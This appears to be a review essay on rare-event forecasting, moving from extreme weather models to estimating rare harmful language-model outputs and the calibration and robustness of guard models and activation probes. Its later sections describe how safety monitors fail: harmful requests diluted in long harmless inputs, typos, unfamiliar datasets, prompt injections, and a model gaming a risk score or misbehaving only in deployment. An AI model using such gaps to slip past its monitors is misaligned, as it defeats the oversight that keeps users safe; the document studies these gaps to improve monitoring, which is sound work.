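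Wessel and colleagues provide better evidence that networks miss fewer records than the physics ensemble. In their tests, 39 to 45% of record heat in 2022 was hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. At weather stations, which are a more independent check, the figures were 62 to 63% for the physics ensemble and 50 to 52% for WeatherNext 2. In three-day forecasts, WeatherNext 2's probabilities for record heat matched the observed frequency almost exactly on average. But a simple statistical correction of the physics ensemble cut its share of missed records to 9 to 16%, so most of that difference came from a correctable bias or too narrow a range of forecasts. The corrected ensemble still scored worse than the networks overall.

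The studies disagree on the direction of the physics ensemble's error. Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it predicted very large ones about eight times too often. The two studies used different reference weather, grids and margins. The choice of reference weather strongly affects which events count as records. Wessel and colleagues counted about 623,000 heat records in ERA5 and 796,000 in the European Centre's operational estimates, but only 317,000 were in both.

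Neither study shows that the networks can forecast events unlike any in their training data. A July temperature that would be a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so the training data may already include similar conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, possibly because it had learned from similar events elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues say their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation and suggest testing for them by removing data from the training set.

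Even ensemble networks still struggle with tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 178 cyclones. The best one predicted the storm's position better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, but it still underestimated peak winds. Part of this error may come from the ERA5 training data, which also underestimates cyclone winds.

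### Giving extremes more weight

A common remedy is to make errors on extreme weather count for more in training. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) reports that giving these errors moderate extra weight improved a regional network's forecasts of heavy rain and strong radar echoes, but that too much weight made the overall distribution of its forecasts less realistic.

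This side effect is predictable when the weight depends on the outcome. If an event has probability p and its occurrences count c times as much as other outcomes, the estimate with the best training score is cp / (cp + 1 − p). If c is 5, a true probability of 1% produces an estimate of 4.8%. Weighting by the input, as Kelly and colleagues do with simulations, avoids this problem.

Giving extremes more weight in training doesn't always improve their detection. *TailWeather* (2026) describes a small correction to FourCastNet's forecasts, trained with more weight on extremes. The correction cut the typical wind error by 30 to 55% a week ahead, but worsened detection of extreme events at every lead time and for every hazard tested. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting* (2026), Ren, Zhang and colleagues instead adjust a network only for the situations in which it fails.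 They report better typhoon forecasts with no loss of accuracy on other weather variables.

All these methods need examples of the event. Sun and colleagues point out that extra weight can improve forecasts of rare weather, but not of weather that is absent from the training data.

### Adding physics or artificial storms

Physical equations still apply beyond the historical record, so combining them with a network could in principle help with unprecedented events. Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 studies and found some of the largest and most consistent gains in such hybrids, although mostly on extremes in general, not specifically on unseen ones.

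*FAST-ML* (2026) combines a simple physical model of cyclone strength with a network trained only on North Atlantic storms. For one Eastern Pacific storm, the hybrid predicted peak winds of 102 knots, close to the observed 105, while a purely data-driven network predicted 79. This encouraging result tests a new region but not a new level of intensity. For two of the most intense storms, with observed peaks of 155 and 145 knots, the hybrid predicted 108 and 119, and the data-driven network predicted 98 and 96. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) finds that another hybrid, NeuralGCM, responds plausibly to oceans 1 or 2°C warmer than today's but departs from physical expectations at 4°C. Adding physics seems to extend the range in which a network is useful, but that range is still limited.

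The missing examples could also come from a simulator. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of a real hurricane until a weather model turned it into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They suggest using such storms as training data. The event would then be rare in the training data rather than absent, provided that the artificial storm is physically realistic and someone thought to create it.

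Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, report a more optimistic result from a removal experiment. They withheld 96 of the most extreme storm periods in southeast Texas, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of a network that generates rainfall. The network could still produce storms beyond the cutoff used for the exclusion. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity. But the researchers had instructed the network to generate an extreme storm. A forecasting network has to predict from the initial weather that an extreme storm is coming, and FourCastNet failed at that step.

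Dewettinck, Van den Bleeken and colleagues (*Can AI Weather Models Extrapolate Extremes?*, 2026) are applying the removal design to extreme rainfall over Western Europe. A physics simulation provides both the training data and the reference, so any difference between the network and the reference would reflect how well the network reproduces the simulator, not errors in the weather record. This would come closer to measuring amortization error in the strict sense. Their abstract describes the design but gives no results.

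## Estimating the probability of rare language-model outputs

Rare language-model outputs are easier to study than extreme storms, because anyone with access to the model can run it again, while forecasters have only a few decades of records. For a given kind of input, each output has a definite probability, and we can estimate it with enough runs, though the number needed can be enormous. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in a hundred million, a test with a million requests will probably find nothing, but a service that handles 2.5 billion requests a day will give that answer about 25 times a day.

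Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs. Most of their methods aren't amortized, because they require a slow calculation for each output, but they could supply reference answers for checking a fast harm estimator. Some of them rely on a fitted distribution that can be badly wrong in the tail.

### Small models with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a version of the problem where they could check the answers. They picked a kind of input, such as random hexadecimal characters, Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and asked how often a model would choose one particular *token* (a word or piece of a word) next. The model always chose its top-rated token, so all the randomness was in the input. They used three small models with one, two and four layers.

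For each of eight kinds of input, "Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" ran each model on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, and counted how often each token came up. The paper then selected 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so simple counting would usually have found no occurrences of a given token.

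Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the target token more likely and reweights the results. One adjusted each position in the input separately. The other used MCMC to search through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that together make the target more likely.

The other two methods, which Wu and Hilton call *activation extrapolation*, record the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a distribution to it, and calculate how much of that distribution would produce the target token. They don't search for inputs that trigger the target. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target's score and the highest score. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations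 into 4.3 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

Importance sampling did best and QLD came next. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same constant answer for every token.

Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation, because importance sampling fails when it can't find an input that triggers the output. Their example is a model that returns a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A model that misbehaves only when it detects an obscure sign of real deployment could be just as hard to trigger.

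### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

To compare estimates across four orders of magnitude, Wu and Hilton needed a score based on relative error. They used the *Itakura–Saito loss*, which for a true probability p and an estimate q is

IS(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, unlike the excess log loss, which is the KL divergence from the first section:

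| True probability | Estimate | Excess log loss (nats) | Itakura–Saito loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00036 | 94.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.000000036 | 94.4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.0095 | 3.6 |

Log loss is also harsher on overestimates, whereas the Itakura–Saito loss is harsher on underestimates, which are the dangerous errors for a guardrail. This is because, for small probabilities, the excess log loss is approximately p × [q/p − ln(q/p) − 1], which is the Itakura–Saito formula with the ratio inverted and the result multiplied by p.

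Developers could in principle train a network with the Itakura–Saito loss. On observed outcomes, the loss amounts to ln q for every example, plus 1/q if the event occurred, where q is the network's predicted probability of the event. But if a harm occurred after the network had given it a probability of one in a million, that single example would add a million to the total, so a few examples could dominate training.

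The loss is also infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling returns zero when none of its sampled inputs triggers the target. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in real use.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replace the Itakura–Saito loss with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they can score the raw estimates. The loss is "proper", meaning that an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The parameter α sets how heavily the loss penalises underestimates. At α = 1.5, a tenfold underestimate is penalised about as much as a tenfold overestimate, and at α = 2 the loss is nearly identical to Itakura–Saito.

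### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu also introduce an estimator of their own, based on *multilevel splitting*. This technique breaks a very rare event into a series of fairly common steps. Their version works as follows:

1. Record the model's final-layer activations on 65,536 ordinary inputs, and fit a distribution to them.
2. Take 2,000 of these activations and score each by how close the target token is to being the model's top choice.
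3. Keep the best 40%, and set a threshold at the lowest score among them.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move each copy in small random steps that follow the fitted distribution, rejecting any step that takes its score below the threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches the point where the target becomes the top choice, then multiply together the fractions that survived each round.

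If 40% survive each round, an event with a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The method needs a fitted distribution because it moves through activations, which, unlike text, can change by small amounts. Parulekar and Liu first rescale the activations so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal spread. They then model each coordinate with a Student-t distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal (Gaussian) one. They set its *degrees of freedom* to 5, where lower values give heavier tails.

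Averaged over the eight kinds of input, the losses on the models with one, two and four layers were:

| Method | Equal penalties (α = 1.5) | Underestimates penalised more (α = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,017, 857 |
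| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,547 |

Importance sampling ranked first in Wu and Hilton's comparison but now ranks last because its estimates of zero are no longer hidden. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD look worse than it was.

The best method depends on the penalty. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, which partly explains its better score at α = 2, where the loss penalizes underestimates more heavily. This cautious bias might suit a safety audit but would also cause false alarms.

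Splitting's advantage with equal penalties is less certain than it looks in the table. A token with a probability of one in a billion turns up about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the estimate used as its true probability has a standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD on every model. Splitting is also slower, taking about 400 seconds per token on the two-layer model, compared with just over one second for QLD.

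### When the fitted tail is too thin

Some of splitting's estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, which Parulekar and Liu call a collapse. To find the cause, they varied the tails of the fitted distribution for three kinds of input, with 12 target tokens each. They used the two-layer model and made one run per token. On hexadecimal characters, the hardest kind of input, the results were:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates that collapsed |
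| --- | --- |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
| Gaussian | 92% |

These percentages are rough because they are based on only 12 tokens, but going from no collapses to 11 is a large effect. The tails made little difference for English words and Python code.

In its ideal form, multilevel splitting is unbiased, which means that its average over many runs equals the probability under the fitted distribution. That distribution may not match the real one. Suppose the target becomes the top choice only when one rescaled coordinate exceeds 6. The probability of this is about one in a billion under a standard normal curve, but about one in 1,100 under a Student-t curve with 5 degrees of freedom. If the real activations follow the Student-t curve but the fitted distribution is normal, splitting will estimate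 about one in a billion, which is almost a million times too low. More samples or longer runs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal the error. Parulekar and Liu ran the method five times on each of 264 targets. For a typical token, the standard deviation between runs was at most 0.1 orders of magnitude, while the errors varied between tokens by 0.7 to 3.1 orders. The runs give similar estimates because they share a fitted distribution, much as independently trained networks can give the same wrong answer because they share a prior.

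The 65,536 recorded activations contain little direct evidence about events much rarer than one in 65,000, so estimates for those events depend on the shape chosen for the curve. They also depend on the assumption that coordinates are independent. When Parulekar and Liu let the coordinates take extreme values together, the one remaining collapse at 5 degrees of freedom disappeared. The sampler may also reach activations that no real text would produce.

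### Splitting the model's own responses

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the fitted distribution by sampling from the language model itself. They fix a prompt, generate many responses in parallel, and pause at intervals to sort the unfinished responses into groups. They then copy responses in small groups and drop some from large ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased for the real model no matter how they form the groups.

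Even so, most individual runs can be wrong. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000 of continuing a children's story in a toxic way. When the groups were random, 91% of runs returned zero. The average stays correct only because the other 9% return estimates that are far too high. Plain sampling with the same 14,336 responses would return zero about 84% of the time, so random grouping did worse than plain sampling.

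When Liu and colleagues grouped responses first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score, the share of zero estimates fell sharply, to between 3 and 9% in the versions they highlight. But the estimates still varied between runs by more than the probability itself, so a single run would be weak evidence that an output is rare enough to ignore.

### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

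A developer also needs to know how a model will behave across the many different queries that users send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows some unwanted behaviour. They do this for a few hundred queries and use the results to forecast the highest value among many thousands.

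The forecast relies on *extreme-value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises. They convert each elicitation probability p into the score −ln(−ln p) and take the ten highest scores in the test. They fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries at or above each of these scores, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

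This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the highest elicitation probability by a constant factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If this continues, one query in 10,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries with one response each would almost certainly not produce the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce it about once in 60 tries.

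Jones and colleagues tested this on attempts to get dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological topics from four Claude models. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts were better with larger test sets.

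For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so ordinary queries largely determined its shape. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Fitting only the highest scores seems to prevent many of these dangerous underestimates.

The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones, that the ten highest scores already show the shape of the tail, and that the line stays straight beyond them. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model would violate the first assumption. Deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would require extrapolating by a factor of a million.

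### Later tests of the forecasts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat collection, and measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

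They trace the forecast's error to several sources. One is which queries happen to end up in the test. When the line is fitted to ten points, this usually pushes the forecast up, which gives some protection against underestimating the risk. Another is curvature in the tail, which can push the forecast either way. The test can also miss a rare kind of query altogether. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of prompts were attacks that a program had optimised to extract a password. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contains none, the line is fitted only to ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low. FourCastNet failed in a similar way when its training data left out the strongest storms.

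Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to fit the forecast. In the password experiment, this cut the forecast's squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. A gentler version cut the error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model trained this way might lower its risk score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. They found no such leaks when they checked one of their trained models.

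Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, report a more favourable result. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests and used 30% of the resulting queries to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but this was a much easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and the random split put rewordings of nearly every request in both. Rare kinds of query were therefore unlikely to be missing from the first group.

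### From tokens to harms

Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer who feared one token could block it. Harmful outputs can be worded in many ways, and the harm often depends on long responses or actions. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence or of a keyword within it. In a smaller test, they sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but a response can contain the keyword without giving usable instructions.

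Angell and colleagues come closer to measuring real harms by having another AI model judge whole responses. They use importance sampling with a version of the target model whose internal activity they altered to make it refuse less often. Across five chat models, their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary responses while using a tenth as many samples. However, 10,000 responses are too few to confirm estimates far below one in 10,000.

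The result is only the probability that the judge flags a response as harmful, and the judge's errors matter more as harms get rarer. Suppose one response in a million is harmful, and the judge also wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. Even a perfect estimate of how often the judge flags responses would then be about 100 times the true probability of harm. If the judge never flags some kind of harm, a perfect estimator would give that harm a probability of zero.

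When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, the judge flagged 1.6% of the answers. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of the requests. If every answer were harmless but the judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000, that figure would still be 63%. The real false-alarm rate is probably lower, because the same test gave only 18% for Olmo-3-7B, but the paper's figures don't separate rare harms from rare mistakes by the judge.

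The estimates are also very sensitive to wording. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was about one in a million. The most effective of the 25 rewordings raised it to 19%. A tiny probability for one query is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user words the same request differently.

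Definitions of harm can also change. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as toxic, then reusing samples drawn under the original definition. With the broadest definition, two methods that had learned to target the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. The method Liu and colleagues developed, which is guided by the model's internal activity, gave estimates within about 2% of the correct value because it had sampled from the original model throughout.

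All these experiments concern single responses. Angell and colleagues suggest extending their method to conversations by simulating the user's replies. The estimate would then also depend on whether the simulated user ever does the unusual things that lead to harm.

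## Safety classifiers and probes already in use

A service that handles millions of requests a day can't sample thousands of answers to each one to estimate how often they would be harmful, so AI companies run a trained classifier alongside the main model and block or review any request or response that scores above a threshold. There is no exact posterior to compare these scores with, so researchers test them against labels from people or other AI models. The errors they measure therefore include amortization error as well as errors caused by wrong labels and missing evidence.

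A *guard model* is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to read a request, with or without its response, and answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard is one example, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, is another. Before it answers, the model gives each possible word a number. If the number is u for "unsafe" and s for "safe", the score is

e^u / (e^u + e^s).

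When "unsafe" is 2 points ahead, for instance, the score is 0.88.

A *probe* is a much smaller classifier that reads the main model's internal activations. The main model already computes these for every token, so a probe adds very little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind the probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein et al., 2026) describes a similar probe with about 350,000 parameters, built for Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters.

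### Why a score need not be a probability of harm

Training with log loss pushes a classifier's score towards the share of similar training examples that are labelled harmful. That label is usually a judgement that the text breaks a policy, and doesn't record whether anyone came to harm.

The share also depends on the mix of training examples, which differs greatly from real traffic. About 62% of the training examples that Kramár and colleagues list are attacks. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into chunks, of which 22% were harmful, but gave the two classes equal weight in training. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) explicitly assume that the labels "unsafe" and "safe" are equally common. Their guard model, LLaDA-Guard, compares how well the text fits each label and uses this assumption to convert the difference into a probability.

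If harmful requests make up half of a classifier's training examples but only one in 100,000 real requests, a score of 0.99 is far too high as an estimate of the probability of harm. The score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying by the real odds of 1 to 99,999 gives a probability of about 0.1%.

This correction works only if harmful and harmless requests each look the same in use as they did in training. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests two kinds of change on a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When the proportions of request types changed, reweighting raised the accuracy of the system's answers from 75% to 94%, but it then answered fewer than half of the requests. When the relationship between requests and correct answers changed, reweighting based on the requests alone couldn't help. New labels restored accuracy after a small change, but again the system left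 about half of the requests unanswered. After a larger change, it stopped answering altogether.

Developers mostly use the score to rank requests, and choose a threshold by testing it on labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error, weighting false alarms on ordinary requests at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions at 2. The threshold therefore reflects how serious the company considers each kind of mistake, and a score above it doesn't mean that harm is likely.

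### When almost every request is harmless

Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of ten million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Alarms | 99 | About 10,000 |
| No alarm | 1 | About 9,989,900 |

Only 99 of about 10,099 alarms, or roughly 1%, are real. An alarm still raises the probability of harm about a thousandfold, but a company that blocked every flagged request would block about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one.

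For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, which is hard to demonstrate. Alfano and colleagues ran several classifiers on 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Some raised no alarms, but that result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.12%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alarm.

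### How well calibrated are guard models?

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the most detailed study of these scores in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, testing nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. To calculate their main measure, *expected calibration error*, they sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and averaged the gap between each bin's confidence and its share of correct predictions. A model that is 95% confident but right 75% of the time has an error of 20 percentage points.

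The average error ranged from 14.4 points for WildGuard to 28.5 for the first Llama Guard on requests, and from 11.4 to 28.0 on responses. Several of the models gave most of their answers with over 90% confidence. Their mistakes also tended to be the more dangerous kind, passing harmful content as safe. Llama Guard 3, for instance, missed 35% of the harmful requests in one large test while flagging only 4% of the harmless ones.

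The error varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard's error was 9 points on one set of requests and 68 on another. It also varied with the AI model that wrote the response, and was 10.5 points on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4 on those from Solar. Liu and colleagues suggest that guards trained on one model's responses handle other models' responses less reliably, and Llama Guard was trained on Llama responses. But the error of a guard trained on responses from many models also varied, from 3 points to 30. These comparisons are rough because each used only 33 to 69 responses, and small samples can produce large errors even when a model is perfectly calibrated. For example, if a bin contains four predictions, each with a 90% chance of being right, the average gap between confidence and accuracy is 13 points.

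When guard models score a response, the request before it can also affect the score. When Liu and colleagues replaced the response with a blank space, Llama Guard 3 gave it an average 63% probability of being safe after a safe request and 16% after an unsafe one, even though a blank response is harmless in both cases.

### What recalibration repaired

*Temperature scaling* divides u and s by a constant chosen on labelled examples, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. Liu and colleagues chose the constant on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. This usually helped a little. For example, it reduced the first Llama Guard's average error on requests from 28.5 to 26.3 points, but it made the best-calibrated guard for responses worse. Scaling worked better when the constant was chosen on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test. On one set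 of requests, this reduced Llama Guard's error from 28.6 to 19.9 points, while the constant from the other benchmark reduced it only to 26.0.

Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores. If a harmful request scores lower than thousands of harmless ones, it still will after scaling, and any threshold low enough to catch it will also flag them.

*Contextual calibration* needs no labelled examples. It gives the guard a blank request, treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias, and divides it out. It improved the average on requests for most of the guards, but not for WildGuard, which rates a blank request as 99.5% likely to be safe. The correction therefore multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, so a score of 0.01 becomes 0.67. The effect on WildGuard's calibration error was:

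| Test of requests | Share harmful | Error before (points) | Error after (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 19.8 | 39.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 31% | 33.8 | 58.7 |
| WildGuardMix | 44% | 19.7 | 18.6 |
| XSTest | 44% | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| Aegis | 65% | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 6.3 | 0.1 |

The near-perfect results come from the two tests with no harmless requests, where a model that labeled every request unsafe with full confidence would have no calibration error. Averages over such benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of calibration in real traffic, where almost everything is harmless.

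Newer guards do somewhat better. Lek and colleagues report an average error of 8.75 points for LLaDA-Guard and 13.84 for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional guard. LLaDA-Guard also made fewer mistakes at over 90% confidence than the other leading guards, although Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking unsafe examples above safe ones.

### Inputs longer than any in training

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, but training a probe on inputs that long takes a lot of compute, so Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short inputs. They tested the probes on long inputs by placing harmful requests before, after or among large amounts of ordinary computer code.

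The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, so a long harmless text can hide a short harmful request. If each of 50 harmful tokens scores +10 and each harmless token scores −1, the average is 4.5 in an input of 100 tokens but −0.99 in one of 100,000, which looks entirely safe. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens, each with a little weight, can still outweigh them.

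Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs. If a harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of scoring high by accident, an input with 900,000 of them would have at least one false high score about 59% of the time. Google's remedy takes an attention-weighted average of the scores in each sliding window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the effect of a single odd token and prevents text outside the window from diluting a harmful passage.

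| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest token | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much. The tests on long and short attacks used different requests, so the window probe's low miss rate on long attacks doesn't show that they are easier to detect than short ones.

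This remedy worked because the researchers knew how long inputs would differ from short ones and could design the probe accordingly. Conversations that turn harmful only after several messages have no such simple fix. They made up 41 of the 3,175 training examples, and the window probe missed 26% of such conversations. They are also harder to classify in general, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as the classifier, missed 14% of them but only 9% of the short attacks.

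### Requests from an unfamiliar source

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives the strongest evidence on how classifiers handle new kinds of request. The study uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Standard tests mix all the datasets and hold out some prompts from each. Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, trained a probe on the others, and tested it on the held-out dataset.

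The study measures accuracy by *AUC*, the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, AUC fell from 0.996 in the standard test to 0.912 with whole datasets held out, so the chance of misranking a pair rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, AUC fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of separately trained probes, which may use different scales, but accuracy on individual datasets fell too. It fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on one dataset, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on another. When HarmBench was held out, the probe detected 43% of its harmful requests.

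The probes had probably learned partly to recognise where a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a feature unrelated to harm, such as email formatting, can predict the label. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the model's internal features 97% of the time. But removing the activation directions that best identified the dataset made the safety probe slightly worse, which suggests that those directions also carry useful information about harm. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none nearly closed the gap.

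Guard models also perform poorly on some kinds of input. Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests but only 27% of hidden instructions. At a similar false-alarm rate, Fomin's probe caught 65% of the plain requests and 53% of the hidden instructions, without training on the dataset being tested.

Much smaller changes to the input can also weaken a probe. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, added about three ordinary typos to each message. For a probe that reads only the last token, AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless messages, the share of malicious messages it missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%. Averaging the activations of the last 16 tokens removed most of the loss, because a typo mainly disturbs the activations close to it.

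The main model can also change after its classifier is trained. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulates model updates by adding noise to the internal representations that a safety classifier reads. At the highest noise level, calibration error rose from 6 points to 27, and the classifier's high-confidence answers were right only 36% of the time. Its average confidence stayed at 70 to 75%, so a company that monitored only confidence might not notice the problem.

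A larger training set doesn't remove the problem. Alfano and colleagues used more than a million labelled chunks and set the threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Their probe detected 93% of harmful chunks in their own test, but 79% of harmful requests from an outside benchmark. The 93% may be too high, because they left out chunks that their labelling model couldn't clearly classify. None of these tests included people who deliberately search for inputs that score low.

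### Passing doubtful cases to a slower model

A *cascade* uses a fast classifier for clear cases and a slower one for the rest. In the version that Kramár and colleagues tested, the fast classifier is a probe with two thresholds. The cascade accepts requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and passes the rest to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as that model, the best cascade passed on about 8% of requests and had a lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Another version still beat Flash and cost about a fiftieth as much to run.

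The slower model can also check alarms. In the earlier example, suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About 94 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. However, missed harms rise from one to about six. The improvement would also be smaller if the slower model tends to misclassify the same harmless requests as the first classifier.

A slower model can miss more harmful content than a probe. In the test by Alfano and colleagues, the language model Kimi K3 detected 73% of harmful chunks, while the probe detected 93% at the same nominal false-alarm setting. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) adds that a model that reasons before answering may reach its token limit before it gives a score.

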